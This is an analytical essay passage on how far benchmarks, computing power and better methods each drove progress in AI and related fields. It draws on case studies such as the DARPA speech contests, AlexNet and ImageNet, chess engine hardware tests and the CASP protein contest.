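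To estimate a delay, we need to know how close other people were to the same result. CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten categories, is a good example. For *How Small is Big Enough?*, Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024) interviewed several researchers from the period, including Rob Fergus, a computer scientist who helped to create CIFAR-10. Fergus doubts that AlexNet would have happened without it, because AlexNet's makers would have found it very difficult to go straight to ImageNet, which was new and large. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, says that work on CIFAR-10 taught them tricks for training deeper networks that they could then apply to ImageNet.

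However, the pictures came from an existing collection, and students at a summer school in August 2008 spent some of their time labeling them. Another group could probably have made a similar dataset fairly quickly once it wanted one. But nobody had, although Bengio says his students were "hungry for that". This evidence fits a delay better than a permanent loss, but we can't tell from it whether the delay would have been six months or five years.

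**Benchmarks with compute frozen.** In this comparison, researchers keep their contests but computing power stops growing. In the invented example, the field stays in the left-hand column, so its best score is 55 and the benchmark's expected contribution is 2.5 points. To estimate the contribution in the real world, we would need to know which methods researchers could still have discovered, how much each would have improved results at the lower level of compute, and how researchers would have adapted their work to the shortage.

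*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides evidence on how much compute it takes to discover better training methods. Barnett listed 36 improvements to training that the developers of two open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had adopted, and added up the compute used in the published experiments behind each one. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About half could also have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s, a type of AI chip that large companies now use by the thousand.

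The estimate that half fits might be too low, since researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop the bad ones sooner. It could also be too high, because published experiments leave out failed attempts, earlier research that the improvement built on, and later tests at larger scale. Researchers might also discover a method without seeing enough reason to adopt it. The new method in the example could be discovered with little compute, but a gain of 5 points would persuade fewer people than a gain of 30. Some real improvements also save more compute at larger scales, so researchers with less compute might find them and pass them over.

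### Causes that run both ways

Each of these counterfactuals changes one thing and lets everything else respond. Compute and benchmarks influence each other, so the responses could be large.

Benchmark scores attract spending on compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that developers buy so much compute because it has reliably made their systems more capable. The paper doesn't isolate the role of benchmarks, but rising scores are one way to show investors that the spending is producing results. Benchmarks may also favour methods that can use the extra compute. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, reports Koch and Peterson's argument that a narrow focus on accuracy suited deep learning, because researchers could reliably raise its scores by scaling up. Koch and Peterson think this partly explains why several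 rival approaches faded after about 2014. If they are right, benchmarks made compute more valuable by favouring methods that needed it.

Cheap compute, in turn, makes new benchmarks feasible. A dataset makes a poor benchmark if most researchers can't afford to train on it. CIFAR-10 had about as many pictures as MNIST but was much harder, and Fergus says it was small enough for students to use on a laptop. That let researchers test one idea after another. Souza and colleagues say computing power was no longer the main obstacle by the time CIFAR-10 appeared in 2009. If the same pictures had been released in 1995, they might have attracted few users.

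People also build benchmarks where they already expect progress. Geoffrey Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky worked on both CIFAR-10 and AlexNet, and they were committed to neural networks before either existed. Some of the progress that follows such a benchmark would probably have come without it, because the same expectation led people to build the benchmark and to work on the problem. A before-and-after comparison would therefore give the benchmark too much credit.

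Finally, finding new methods takes compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, over five times Epoch AI's figure for training the paper's best-known model. Among improvements that needed significant compute, Barnett finds that the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money on their experiments.

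However, a quarter of the 36 improvements used negligible compute, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and so didn't need a full training run to show that they worked. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, took very little total calculation, but its developers had to test it on a large cluster.

Besiroglu and colleagues approach the question from economics. They collected 151 deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021 and tested on ImageNet or on COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in pictures. They then related each model's improvement over the systems that researchers at the time regarded as its baseline to two inputs: the compute it used, and the "human capital" of its authors, which they estimated from the authors' publication records. In simplified form, their equation is

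rate of improvement = constant × S^γ × C^β

where S is human capital and C is compute. The exponents give the percentage rise in the rate of improvement that goes with a 1% rise in each input. With both benchmarks combined, β is between 0.145 and 0.176 and γ is between 0.278 and 0.298. So doubling the compute goes with improvement that is 11–13% faster, and doubling the human capital goes with improvement that is 21–23% faster.

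From these and separate estimates for each benchmark, they calculate that a research group making the best use of its money would spend 29–44% of it on computing. In most other American science and engineering, equipment takes less than 20%. The 29–44% range is β/(β + γ), which is a guide to how a group should divide its next budget and assumes a competitive market. It does not measure compute's share of progress in computer vision. If compute grew a thousandfold over a period while the supply of skilled researchers doubled, compute would account for far more than 44% of the growth in inputs.

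The estimate is still useful because it suggests methods and compute are hard to separate even in principle. Someone who credits a better network design to human ingenuity is also crediting the computers that let its inventors test it. The regression can't show what benchmarks added, since both benchmarks existed for nearly all of the period and supplied the measure of improvement. Besiroglu and colleagues would have preferred to study more fields but found no objective measure of performance in some of them.

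### How a study could isolate the effect

Economists often face this problem when a law or technology reaches different places at different times. They compare the change in places that have it with the change over the same period in places that don't yet. This method, called difference-in-differences, could work for benchmarks.

Suppose a hundred similar tasks start at a score of 50 and gain access to much more compute. Fifty of them get a benchmark, and researchers on all fifty adopt the new method and reach 90. Researchers on half of the other fifty also adopt it, so the tasks without benchmarks average 75. The tasks with benchmarks gained 40 points and the others gained 25. The difference of 15 points is the same contribution as before, but this time the researcher has estimated p from the comparison tasks instead of assuming it. Benchmarks could also be introduced at different dates,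 so that tasks without one yet serve as the comparison for tasks that have one.

*How Divorce Reforms Induced Married Couples to Supply More Labor* (2026), which uses this design for a different question, first assumes that the expected outcome without the reform is α_i + β_t. For benchmarks, α_i would be the usual level of performance on task i, and β_t would be a change in year t that all tasks share, such as cheaper chips. This assumption, called parallel trends, fails if people build benchmarks for tasks that are about to improve anyway. The paper also assumes that nobody responds to the reform before it arrives. This assumption could fail for benchmarks too, since Hinton was talking about CIFAR-10 before its release and Bengio's group already knew about it.

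The choice of statistical model also matters. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of an AI coding tool that software projects adopted at different times, warns that the standard regression can give biased results when effects change over time. A benchmark's effect probably would change, since it might grow as compute grows and shrink as researchers working on other tasks find the method on their own. Newer estimators address this problem but still require parallel trends.

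A more practical difficulty is that there are usually no scores from before a benchmark existed. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) collects data on 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language, which would give a researcher plenty of start dates. But to measure progress before those dates, the researcher would have to find old programs, get them running and test them all on new data. The researcher would also have to decide what counts as a benchmark's start, since many of the 3,765 were never widely used.

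Tasks also affect one another. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that researchers often adopt datasets that others built for a different task. Methods that did well on ImageNet have also helped with language, audio and games. The study will underestimate a benchmark's effect if the benchmark helps the comparison tasks too, and overestimate it if the benchmark draws good researchers away from them. In *On Benchmarks*, the economist Eva Vivalt predicts that some social scientists will instead move to areas without benchmarks, where weak work is easier to defend.

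Choosing at random when to build each benchmark would solve part of this problem. A funder with twenty suitable tasks and enough money to build two benchmarks a year could draw lots for the order. Expected progress would then not affect when each benchmark was built, although researchers could still move between tasks and methods could still spread. Even a perfect lottery would only measure what one more benchmark adds in a field that already has many. It wouldn't show how machine learning would have developed without benchmarks.

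No published study seems to have used staggered benchmark dates to estimate their effect on technical progress, but researchers have applied similar methods to related questions. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) uses difference-in-differences to estimate deep learning's effect on other fields. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows scientists' careers before and after the 2012 shift to deep learning, and states that none of its analyses identifies a causal effect.

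Souza and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a benchmark in their study of CIFAR-10. They compared citations to 28,393 papers published between 2010 and 2022 that mention image datasets, controlling for factors such as the number of authors and the year. Between 2010 and 2014, papers that mentioned only CIFAR-10 received 64% more scientific citations than papers that used other datasets. Over the whole period, they received no more scientific citations than the others, but 52% more citations from patents.

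These results show that early work on CIFAR-10 was influential, but not that the dataset made it so. Good researchers may simply have been more likely to choose it. The comparison papers also used labelled datasets, many of them benchmarks, so the study has no comparison group without benchmarks. It also leaves out the 23 most-cited papers as outliers, including the one that introduced residual networks, a design still in wide use. Excluding them is reasonable for estimating an average, but they are the most important papers if a benchmark's main value lies in helping a few exceptional ideas succeed. Souza and colleagues call their study primarily descriptive and suggest that later researchers look for outside events that affected which datasets were available. An example would be a legal dispute that delayed one dataset but not a similar one.

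## The history of speech and image recognition as evidence

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, by the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024), is an unusually detailed study of how benchmarks changed AI research. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including officials who introduced benchmarks at DARPA and NIST, and read archives such as the papers of Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of rule-based AI. To check what people told them, they searched 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for keywords tied to five approaches to AI, and estimated how quickly new papers on each appeared.

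They conclude that benchmarks reorganised a divided field around tasks on which everyone could measure progress. Deep learning later took over because it could make better use of large datasets and new hardware than its rivals, not, in their view, because of any major intellectual advance. So they credit benchmarks with making steady progress possible, and data and compute with deciding which method won.

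Koch and Peterson's case for benchmarks begins with the decades before DARPA adopted them. From the 1960s, DARPA gave large grants to a few leading researchers and asked for little in return. Its programme managers often could not judge the work, so according to a history Koch and Peterson quote, they watched how nervous speakers looked at meetings and how the other grant holders reacted. The leading groups disagreed about what intelligence was, and no result could settle the argument.

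But the computers of those decades were too weak for much beyond puzzles and simplified worlds, so the field lacked computing power as well as a common test. Hardt, however, writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks first appeared in the late 1950s and had some use in the 1960s before going dormant. If those early benchmarks achieved little, weak computers may be part of the reason.

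### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

Speech recognition had received little money since 1969, when John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in which researchers' programs would transcribe recordings they had not processed before. The entrant whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and all entrants would have to share their methods.

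Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system, and BBN Technologies entered a statistical one called a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the audible result of a hidden sequence of states, such as the sounds that make up a word. The model estimates probabilities from recordings and uses them to find the most likely sequence for a new recording. The statistical model won narrowly in 1987 and decisively in 1988, when five more teams took part.

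Hidden Markov models date from the 1960s. John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's entry, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to deride them as "dumb engineering". Koch and Peterson think the models had looked unpromising largely because computers were too slow, and digital recordings too scarce, to train anything with so many parameters. If they are right, faster computers and more data had already made the models practical, and the contest revealed this.

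Sutton's history of the same field supports this reading, but it places the victory of statistical methods in the 1970s. Koch and Peterson describe the speech research of 1972 to 1975 as a last attempt with rule-based methods, and say the 1987 result surprised everyone involved. If Sutton is right about the earlier competition, researchers saw a statistical method win and were still surprised a decade later, so a contest result was not enough to convert them while computers were small.

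Better computers may not have been enough either. The first contest could change who believed in the method and who got funding, although it didn't lead to the invention, since BBN already had a working model by then. Without a score, DARPA's managers would have had to choose between a respected university group and a technique that linguists looked down on, and they had a poor record of judging such things.

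Repeating the contest so soon also gave researchers a much clearer answer than one result could. At the pace of Moore's law, computing power grows only about 40% in a year, so faster hardware is unlikely to explain why a narrow win became a decisive one. BBN may have improved its system, or the first result may have been close by chance.

Shared tests also sped up daily work. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) cites the computational linguist Kenneth Church's recollection that researchers went from updating their results twice a year to evaluating experiments every hour. Major breakthroughs remained rare, but researchers could now see small improvements and keep them. This is probably the strongest evidence from speech recognition that benchmarks helped produce progress as well as measure it. But hourly evaluation also required computers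 fast enough to finish the work within the hour.

Most plausibly, the contests led funders and researchers to back hidden Markov models sooner after computers could run them well. We can only guess how long they would have waited otherwise. DARPA's tests also provided shared recordings, so without the contests there might have been less training data.

### A 1989 network on new hardware

The ImageNet contest of 2012 is the most famous episode in this history, and both sides can cite it as evidence. AlexNet won with an error rate more than 10 percentage points lower than any competitor's. Koch and Peterson call its design nearly identical to that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989. LeCun's network had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Andrej Karpathy, who later reran the 1989 network with modern methods, also concluded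 that the overall design had not changed much.

Researchers could train a network as large as AlexNet because they used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that manufacturers had developed for video games and film effects. Hooker (2020) points out in *The Hardware Lottery* that researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989 but lacked a suitable machine. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, which a computer can split into many simple calculations and do all at once. An ordinary processor is good at complicated instructions but has to move data through a single narrow channel to and from its memory. GPUs are much better at doing simple calculations in parallel.

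Hooker notes that Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker's point differs from Sutton's because it concerns the kind of computation researchers have rather than the amount. By Hooker's figures, the performance of ordinary processors grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, yet most researchers still did not regard deep neural networks as promising. Companies and laboratories had tried to build special hardware for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving it. The games industry eventually funded the development of suitable chips, though it did not intend them for neural networks.

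Nobody built the GPUs of the 2000s to win image recognition contests, so benchmarks were not responsible for the chips that AlexNet used. Benchmark scores may, however, have attracted some of the more recent spending on chips.

Along with hardware, difficulties with training and software contributed to the delay. Koch and Peterson report that neural networks were notoriously awkward to train. They needed a lot of adjustment and repeated attempts, with no guarantee of finding the best solution, whereas support vector machines had attractive mathematical guarantees. Hooker also points to software, since the programming languages AI researchers favoured until the mid-1990s suited logical rules and made neural networks cumbersome to write.

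### What the contest added to the hardware

The dates show roughly how long researchers took to switch to neural networks once they could afford to train large ones:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Researchers run convolutional networks for reading documents on GPUs |
| 2007 | Andrew Ng and his students show that GPUs greatly speed up neural network training |
| 2009 | The ImageNet dataset appears |
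| 2010 | The annual ImageNet contest begins; large neural networks trained on GPUs excel at reading handwritten digits |
| 2011 | Google founds its deep learning group, Google Brain |
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest |
| 2013 | The number of new papers on neural networks takes off |

Researchers had the chips by about 2007 and a large enough set of labelled pictures by 2009, but most didn't take up neural networks until 2013. Koch and Peterson estimate that publication on neural networks jumped immediately after AlexNet's win. Neither the earlier demonstrations with GPUs nor the good scores on handwritten digits had produced a similar jump. Earlier neural networks had also used GPUs and large datasets, but AlexNet was the first to beat every other kind of method by a wide margin in a contest the whole field was watching. Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*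 (2021), calls the contest "a striking showcase" for deep learning, which is a fair description because the contest drew attention to an advantage that already existed.

This supports Wilson's claim that deep learning would have come later without benchmarks, but "many years" looks too long. Google set up its group before AlexNet won, so at least one rich company was already investing in neural networks. Koch and Peterson mention parallel trends on other vision datasets and in language processing. Once a few GPUs could replace 16,000 processor cores, any well-equipped university group could have produced an impressive demonstration. A delay of perhaps two to five years fits these facts better than ten, though ten years remains possible.

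That estimate assumes the pictures would still have existed. If ImageNet had not existed at all, AlexNet would also have lacked the 1.3 million labelled examples it was trained on, and the delay could have been longer.

### How accuracy scores favoured scale

Koch and Peterson argue that accuracy scores suited deep learning. If they are right, benchmarks helped create the demand for compute, so the two explanations for progress can be combined.

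Early machine learning papers often charted accuracy against the number of training examples. These charts, called learning curves, gave researchers a reason to design methods that needed few examples. Tables of accuracy scores gradually replaced them, and the safest way to get a paper accepted became to take the method with the best score and improve it slightly. One scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the "path of least resistance", because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas intellectual breakthroughs were unpredictable.

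A later version of their study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes how benchmark scores encouraged researchers to use deep learning, which in turn made them more dependent on the scores. Reviewers can't easily judge large neural networks by theory or explanation because the networks are so hard to interpret, so benchmark scores become the main way to compare them.

The publication estimates fit this account, but they need careful reading. The number of papers on the rival methods stayed roughly level after 2013 while the field as a whole grew very fast, so their share shrank. Researchers may have abandoned these methods because the scoring was too narrow, or newcomers may have chosen the method that worked best.

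The history of the 1990s and 2000s suggests that accuracy scores alone did not push the field towards scale. Benchmarks were already central to machine learning, yet decision trees, Bayesian models, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular at times. Koch and Peterson explain that these methods were about equally accurate when data and computing power were limited, and that reviewers still cared about theory and efficiency. Scoring stayed much the same over the two decades, but the supply of data and suitable chips grew just before the field narrowed.

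Companies might also have pursued scale without any public leaderboard. Google and Facebook had huge stores of data and made money from predicting which advertisements people would click, so greater accuracy was worth paying for. To show that benchmarks caused the growth in compute, one would need evidence that public scores led companies to spend more than their own products justified, or to spend sooner.

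If benchmarks did steer researchers towards compute, this clearly brought quick gains, but it's not obvious that it sped up progress in the long run. The same incentives discouraged people from exploring other methods, one of which might have done better with the same investment. Benchmarks would then deserve credit for some of the growth in compute, but also blame for whatever progress the field missed, and there is no way to measure that missed progress from the historical record.

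Hooker raises a similar concern without relying on benchmarks. In a hardware lottery, an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her example is capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other chips optimised for multiplying tables of numbers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, which may keep their lead over other ways of generating text partly because chip makers design chips for them.

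The two explanations can reinforce each other. A good idea on unsuitable hardware can score as poorly on a leaderboard as a bad idea. If capsule networks train too slowly for anyone to make them large, they will score poorly, and researchers will reasonably move on. Scoring methods by accuracy therefore tends to favor those that have already won the hardware lottery. But a contest can also help an outsider with unusual equipment, as it did in 2012, when most of the field was not yet using GPUs.

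Researchers can also influence which hardware succeeds, rather than leaving it to chance. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that they can create a market for chips that are not yet widely available by writing algorithms for them. Creating that market is easier with an established method than with a new one. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and manufacturers want some assurance that customers will still need it afterwards.

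### Which groups set the records

Histories based on interviews and turning points can exaggerate the importance of a few famous people, so it helps to look at many results at once. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, analysed about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks. They traced each result to its paper and grouped the researchers and institutions into communities, using co-authorship and other links. Communities that combined different kinds of institution, such as universities and companies, and communities that persevered with a benchmark were more likely to improve on the previous best result.

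*AI research* (2021), by the European Commission's AI Watch, summarises the study and adds that a community was more likely to set a record if it included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. One would expect this if compute and data drove the results. But these companies could also offer large salaries and had many of the best researchers, so their presence is a poor measure of compute. The success of partnerships with universities also suggests that compute was not all that mattered.

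The finding about perseverance is more favourable to benchmarks, since a fixed task gives a group something to persevere with. Another possible explanation is that a group that enters ten times has more chances to set a record than one that enters once. The paper also warns that its results can't be extrapolated beyond the popular benchmarks it selected. The comparison leaves out tasks that nobody turned into a benchmark, or that few people cared about.

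*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* sorted 1,079 records of improving benchmark scores by their shape. About 460 resembled continuous growth, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stalled before a burst of progress. In the stalled cases, the benchmark was available the whole time, so its existence can't explain why progress came when it did. Someone must have brought a new method, more compute or data, or fresh interest in the task. The benchmark may still have helped people notice the improvement and copy it.

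### The limits of testimony

Koch and Peterson's interviews are most useful for learning what people wanted and believed. For example, Sears wanted a way to show results for a small budget, and linguists looked down on hidden Markov models. Witnesses have a much harder time saying what would have happened if DARPA had not held the contest, because they only saw what happened with it.

Many of the witnesses also have a stake in the answer. For the speech contests, Koch and Peterson interviewed officials who had introduced the tests and a scientist from the winning team. Many leading figures in rule-based AI had died, so Koch and Peterson relied on archives and on interviews with those figures' former students and colleagues. They also interviewed prominent critics of deep learning, which makes their account of recent years more balanced. But even a fair-minded witness who knows that statistical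 methods won may remember the victory as more inevitable, or the deciding contest as more important, than it seemed at the time.

The publication counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but they begin in 1993, five years after the second speech contest, so they can't test the claim that benchmarks rescued the field in the late 1980s. That claim rests on interviews and documents. For the later period, the counts show when researchers changed direction, but not how much of the change came from the contest, because GPUs, ImageNet and corporate money all arrived within a few years of it.

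Hooker faces the same difficulty with hardware, acknowledging that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. Neural networks are a persuasive example because they eventually succeeded, showing that earlier researchers were wrong to dismiss them. For an idea that has not yet succeeded, such as capsule networks, nobody knows whether the problem is the hardware or the idea.

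Records from before the results were known would be better evidence than recollections. Grant applications and purchase orders from 2010 and 2011, for example, might show how many laboratories were already buying GPUs for neural networks. If dozens were, the ImageNet contest probably brought the change forward by only a year or two. If almost none were, Wilson's longer delay would be more plausible.

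## Comparisons between fields and between periods

Some fields had far more computing power than others, some had public contests, and some published their code. These differences can serve as natural experiments when one possible cause changed and the others stayed much the same. Usually several causes changed at once, so the value of a comparison depends on what else varied.

### Computing power in five fields

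Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. For each field they fitted the line

performance = a + b × log10(computing power)

so that every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount, b. They then calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

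Steady gains can require exponential growth in computing power. A chess program, for example, looks ahead through possible moves and replies. If each player always has 10 moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. A hundredfold increase in computing power therefore lets the program look two moves further ahead. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height takes eight times as much calculation.

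| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Variation explained, using changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | error smaller by 0.30–0.36°F | 73–94% | 0.4–37% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

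Elo points rate players' strength in games, and a player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% of the available points. The oil result covers only BP, because the records for ExxonMobil and Total were too short, and Thompson and colleagues distrusted Chevron's. It explains only the variation around the long-term trend in drilling success, not the trend itself.

The third column may overstate the contribution of computing power, which appears dominant in nearly every field. Algorithms improved over the same decades, and if they did so at a steady pace, the shares for computing power include their contribution too. Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in an appendix, comparing the change in performance from one observation to the next with the change in computing power. Most of the shares are much lower in this analysis, shown in the last column,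 and the 95% for proteins is based on only four changes.

For chess, the estimates in the main analysis and the appendix differ enough to reverse the conclusion. Programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, while their computing power grew tenfold about every seven years. The main analysis estimates a gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase, so computing power would account for 34 of the 37.6 points. The appendix estimates a gain of only 93 points, so computing power would account for 13. The lower estimate is probably too low, since programmers need time to adapt their software to new machines, and errors in the records weaken the measured link between changes in computing power and changes in Elo. Still, the main analysis does not establish that computing power contributed 90% of the gain.

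Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language by pointing to engineers' experiments. For example, the US weather agency NOAA tests whether a faster computer would help by letting a forecast run for longer than usual. Such tests are good evidence that computing power improves forecasts, but they don't show how much of the past improvement came from it. Thompson and colleagues also say that their figures for computing power implicitly include "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", so the estimates are compatible with a large role for better methods.

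In all five fields, computing power varied while the measure of success stayed much the same, so the shares don't measure what benchmarks added. Weather and oil are still informative, because the feedback in those fields doesn't depend on anyone designing a benchmark. Forecasters learn within days whether they were right, and drillers can easily tell when a well is dry. In image recognition, somebody has to label the photographs before there is any such feedback. The average error in NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, which suggests that a field can improve for decades without the kind of leaderboard that machine learning had, if it gets clear feedback some other way.

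### Old chess programs on new computers

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated a smaller role for hardware. She found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware in chess and Go, logic problems, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. By her estimates, hardware typically accounted for between half and two-thirds of the combined gain, and for about half in chess and Go.

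Grace took the total progress and subtracted what faster hardware would have contributed. This is difficult when hardware and software improve together. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to much faster machines at about the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and ratings on its list jumped. Grace could attribute part of the jump to the program only because ratings also jumped on two other lists, whose hardware had not changed.

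A better test is to run an old program and a new one on both old and new computers. This gives four scores, including the two missing from the historical record: the old program on the new computer and the new program on the old one. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers*, offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a careful version of this test. He wanted to separate software that is better regardless of the hardware from software that is better only because its designers adapted it to bigger machines.

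In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) tested old chess programs on faster hardware. The first, Rebel 6.0 from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a modern version of Stockfish, a leading free program, which showed that Rebel was worse but not by how much. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about 8 times faster in those years, but Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13.

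With 8 times the computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points. On equal hardware, a newer version was 379 points stronger on a list that compares many programs, or 631 points stronger when versions of Stockfish played only each other. Hippke divided 189 by these gaps and concluded that computing power explains 30–50% of the progress. But because the hardware was equal, the gaps measure only the software gain. Dividing 189 by the combined hardware and software gain instead puts computing power's share at 23–33%. Measured in doublings of computing power, hardware contributed three and software the equivalent of five, so hardware's share of the progress is 38%.

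These results come from one family of programs playing games of 30 seconds or less. An informal match points the same way. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) ran a new program on a smartphone against a 2006 program on a desktop computer that was about 50 times faster. The new program won four games and drew two. Six games is a small sample, and the company that published the result sells Komodo, but a 50-fold speed advantage should have been decisive if software had hardly improved.

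The recent tests don't necessarily contradict the higher figure from Thompson and colleagues, whose records go back to 1957. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke repeatedly halved the computing power available to Stockfish 8. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions per move, lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points, while the last, from about 8,500 positions to 4,300, lowered it by 335. Extra computing power probably improved play much more on the slow machines of earlier decades than it does now.

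*Measuring hardware overhang*, an earlier post by Hippke, reports that chess programs using neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than conventional programs do, so part of the neural network programs' lead over conventional ones depends on both the new design and the new computers.

Hardware also helps programmers find better software. According to a discussion under Hippke's post on Stockfish 8, developers test code changes by playing thousands of very fast games. This is a private benchmark in constant use, and it needs a lot of computing power. The chess comparisons can't show how much slower progress would have been without this testing, because such tests and public rating lists were available for both the old and new versions of Stockfish.

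Grace also found signs that people single out tasks that are already improving, which would bias comparisons between fields with and without benchmarks. In regular competitions, programs that solve logic problems improved by 5–15% a year. Examples that a researcher picked afterwards to illustrate progress improved far faster, and the time taken to solve one fell from more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. Grace adds that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially if researchers use the measures to guide their work. A field with a benchmark can therefore appear to improve quickly because the benchmark helped, because the benchmark covers only the part that improved, or both.

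### A protein contest that stayed in place

The protein-structure contest CASP, running since 1994, allows a different comparison because the contest stayed much the same while the pace of improvement changed. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have recently worked out, or are about to, but have not yet published, and give each group the sequences and three weeks to predict the shapes. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* calls the procedure double-blind. Since the answers are not public, nobody can tune a method to them in advance.

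The main score, GDT-TS, compares the predicted position of one carbon atom in each unit of the protein's chain with its true position. Assessors calculate the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions and average the four percentages. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a score of about 20 means the prediction is largely random.

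Progress before DeepMind entered was slow but substantial. In the rounds from 1998 to 2002, most of it came from better tools for finding related proteins whose structures were already known. Methods that used the physics of proteins had some impressive successes with small proteins but worked less well on larger ones. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, a report on the 2006 round, says that the quality of typical predictions of medium difficulty had roughly doubled in 12 years, although changes between rounds were often modest.

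Then DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold2, won by a wide margin in 2020. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold2's ranking score was two to three times that of the next groups, depending on the type of protein. This score measures how far a group stands above the average entrant, so the predictions weren't necessarily two or three times as accurate. Other groups also made major improvements that year.

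Several inputs changed while the contest stayed the same. DeepMind brought deep learning specialists, a new network design and far more computing power than most groups had. Biologists also kept adding sequences and structures to public databases. AlphaFold2 used the sequences to look for pairs of positions that tend to mutate together, which suggests they touch in the folded protein.

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the contribution of computing power, but they found usable figures for only five systems among about 200 papers. Across these five, ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 6.7 points. The systems also used different methods, so some of that gain must be due to the methods.

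An experiment in the paper's appendix avoids this problem. Rosetta@home, which uses volunteers' computers, kept its method fixed and calculated more candidate structures for each protein. According to the regression table, each tenfold increase in computing power added between 0.3 and 0.8 points on the 100-point scale. The text beside the table instead gives increases of 3–8%. But even if the text is right, the hardest proteins, on which the 6.7 figure is based, gained less than half as much as the comparison across systems suggests.

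So more computing power alone probably would not have produced the jump, at least with Rosetta's method. It may still have been essential for training AlphaFold2. Nobody has shown that a similar design could have succeeded on a typical university group's budget.

CASP had little to do with supplying training data, because the large archive of known structures comes from experimental biologists. ImageNet, by contrast, provided both the contest and the training pictures. CASP contributed more clearly to selecting methods. Many of the advances of the previous two decades were first shown publicly there, and AlphaFold2 built on some of them, such as predicting which parts of a protein touch. The blind test also gave biologists a reason to immediately believe DeepMind's results.

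Without CASP, DeepMind could have tested its system on newly solved protein structures kept out of the training data. It would have needed longer to convince outsiders, and it might have chosen a different problem. The contest therefore probably did more to prepare for AlphaFold2's jump in accuracy than to cause it. No one knows how much sooner AlphaFold2 arrived because of the contest.

### Fields that lack one of the practices

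Donoho illustrates his claim that fields move more slowly without shared data, shared code or challenges with a table of examples, simplified here:

| What the field lacks | What this prevents | Donoho's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Agreeing on a defined task | Exploratory data analysis |
| Shared code | Building on other people's code | The Netflix contest, DARPA's biometric challenges |
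| Shared data | Working from a common dataset | Clinical research on human subjects |

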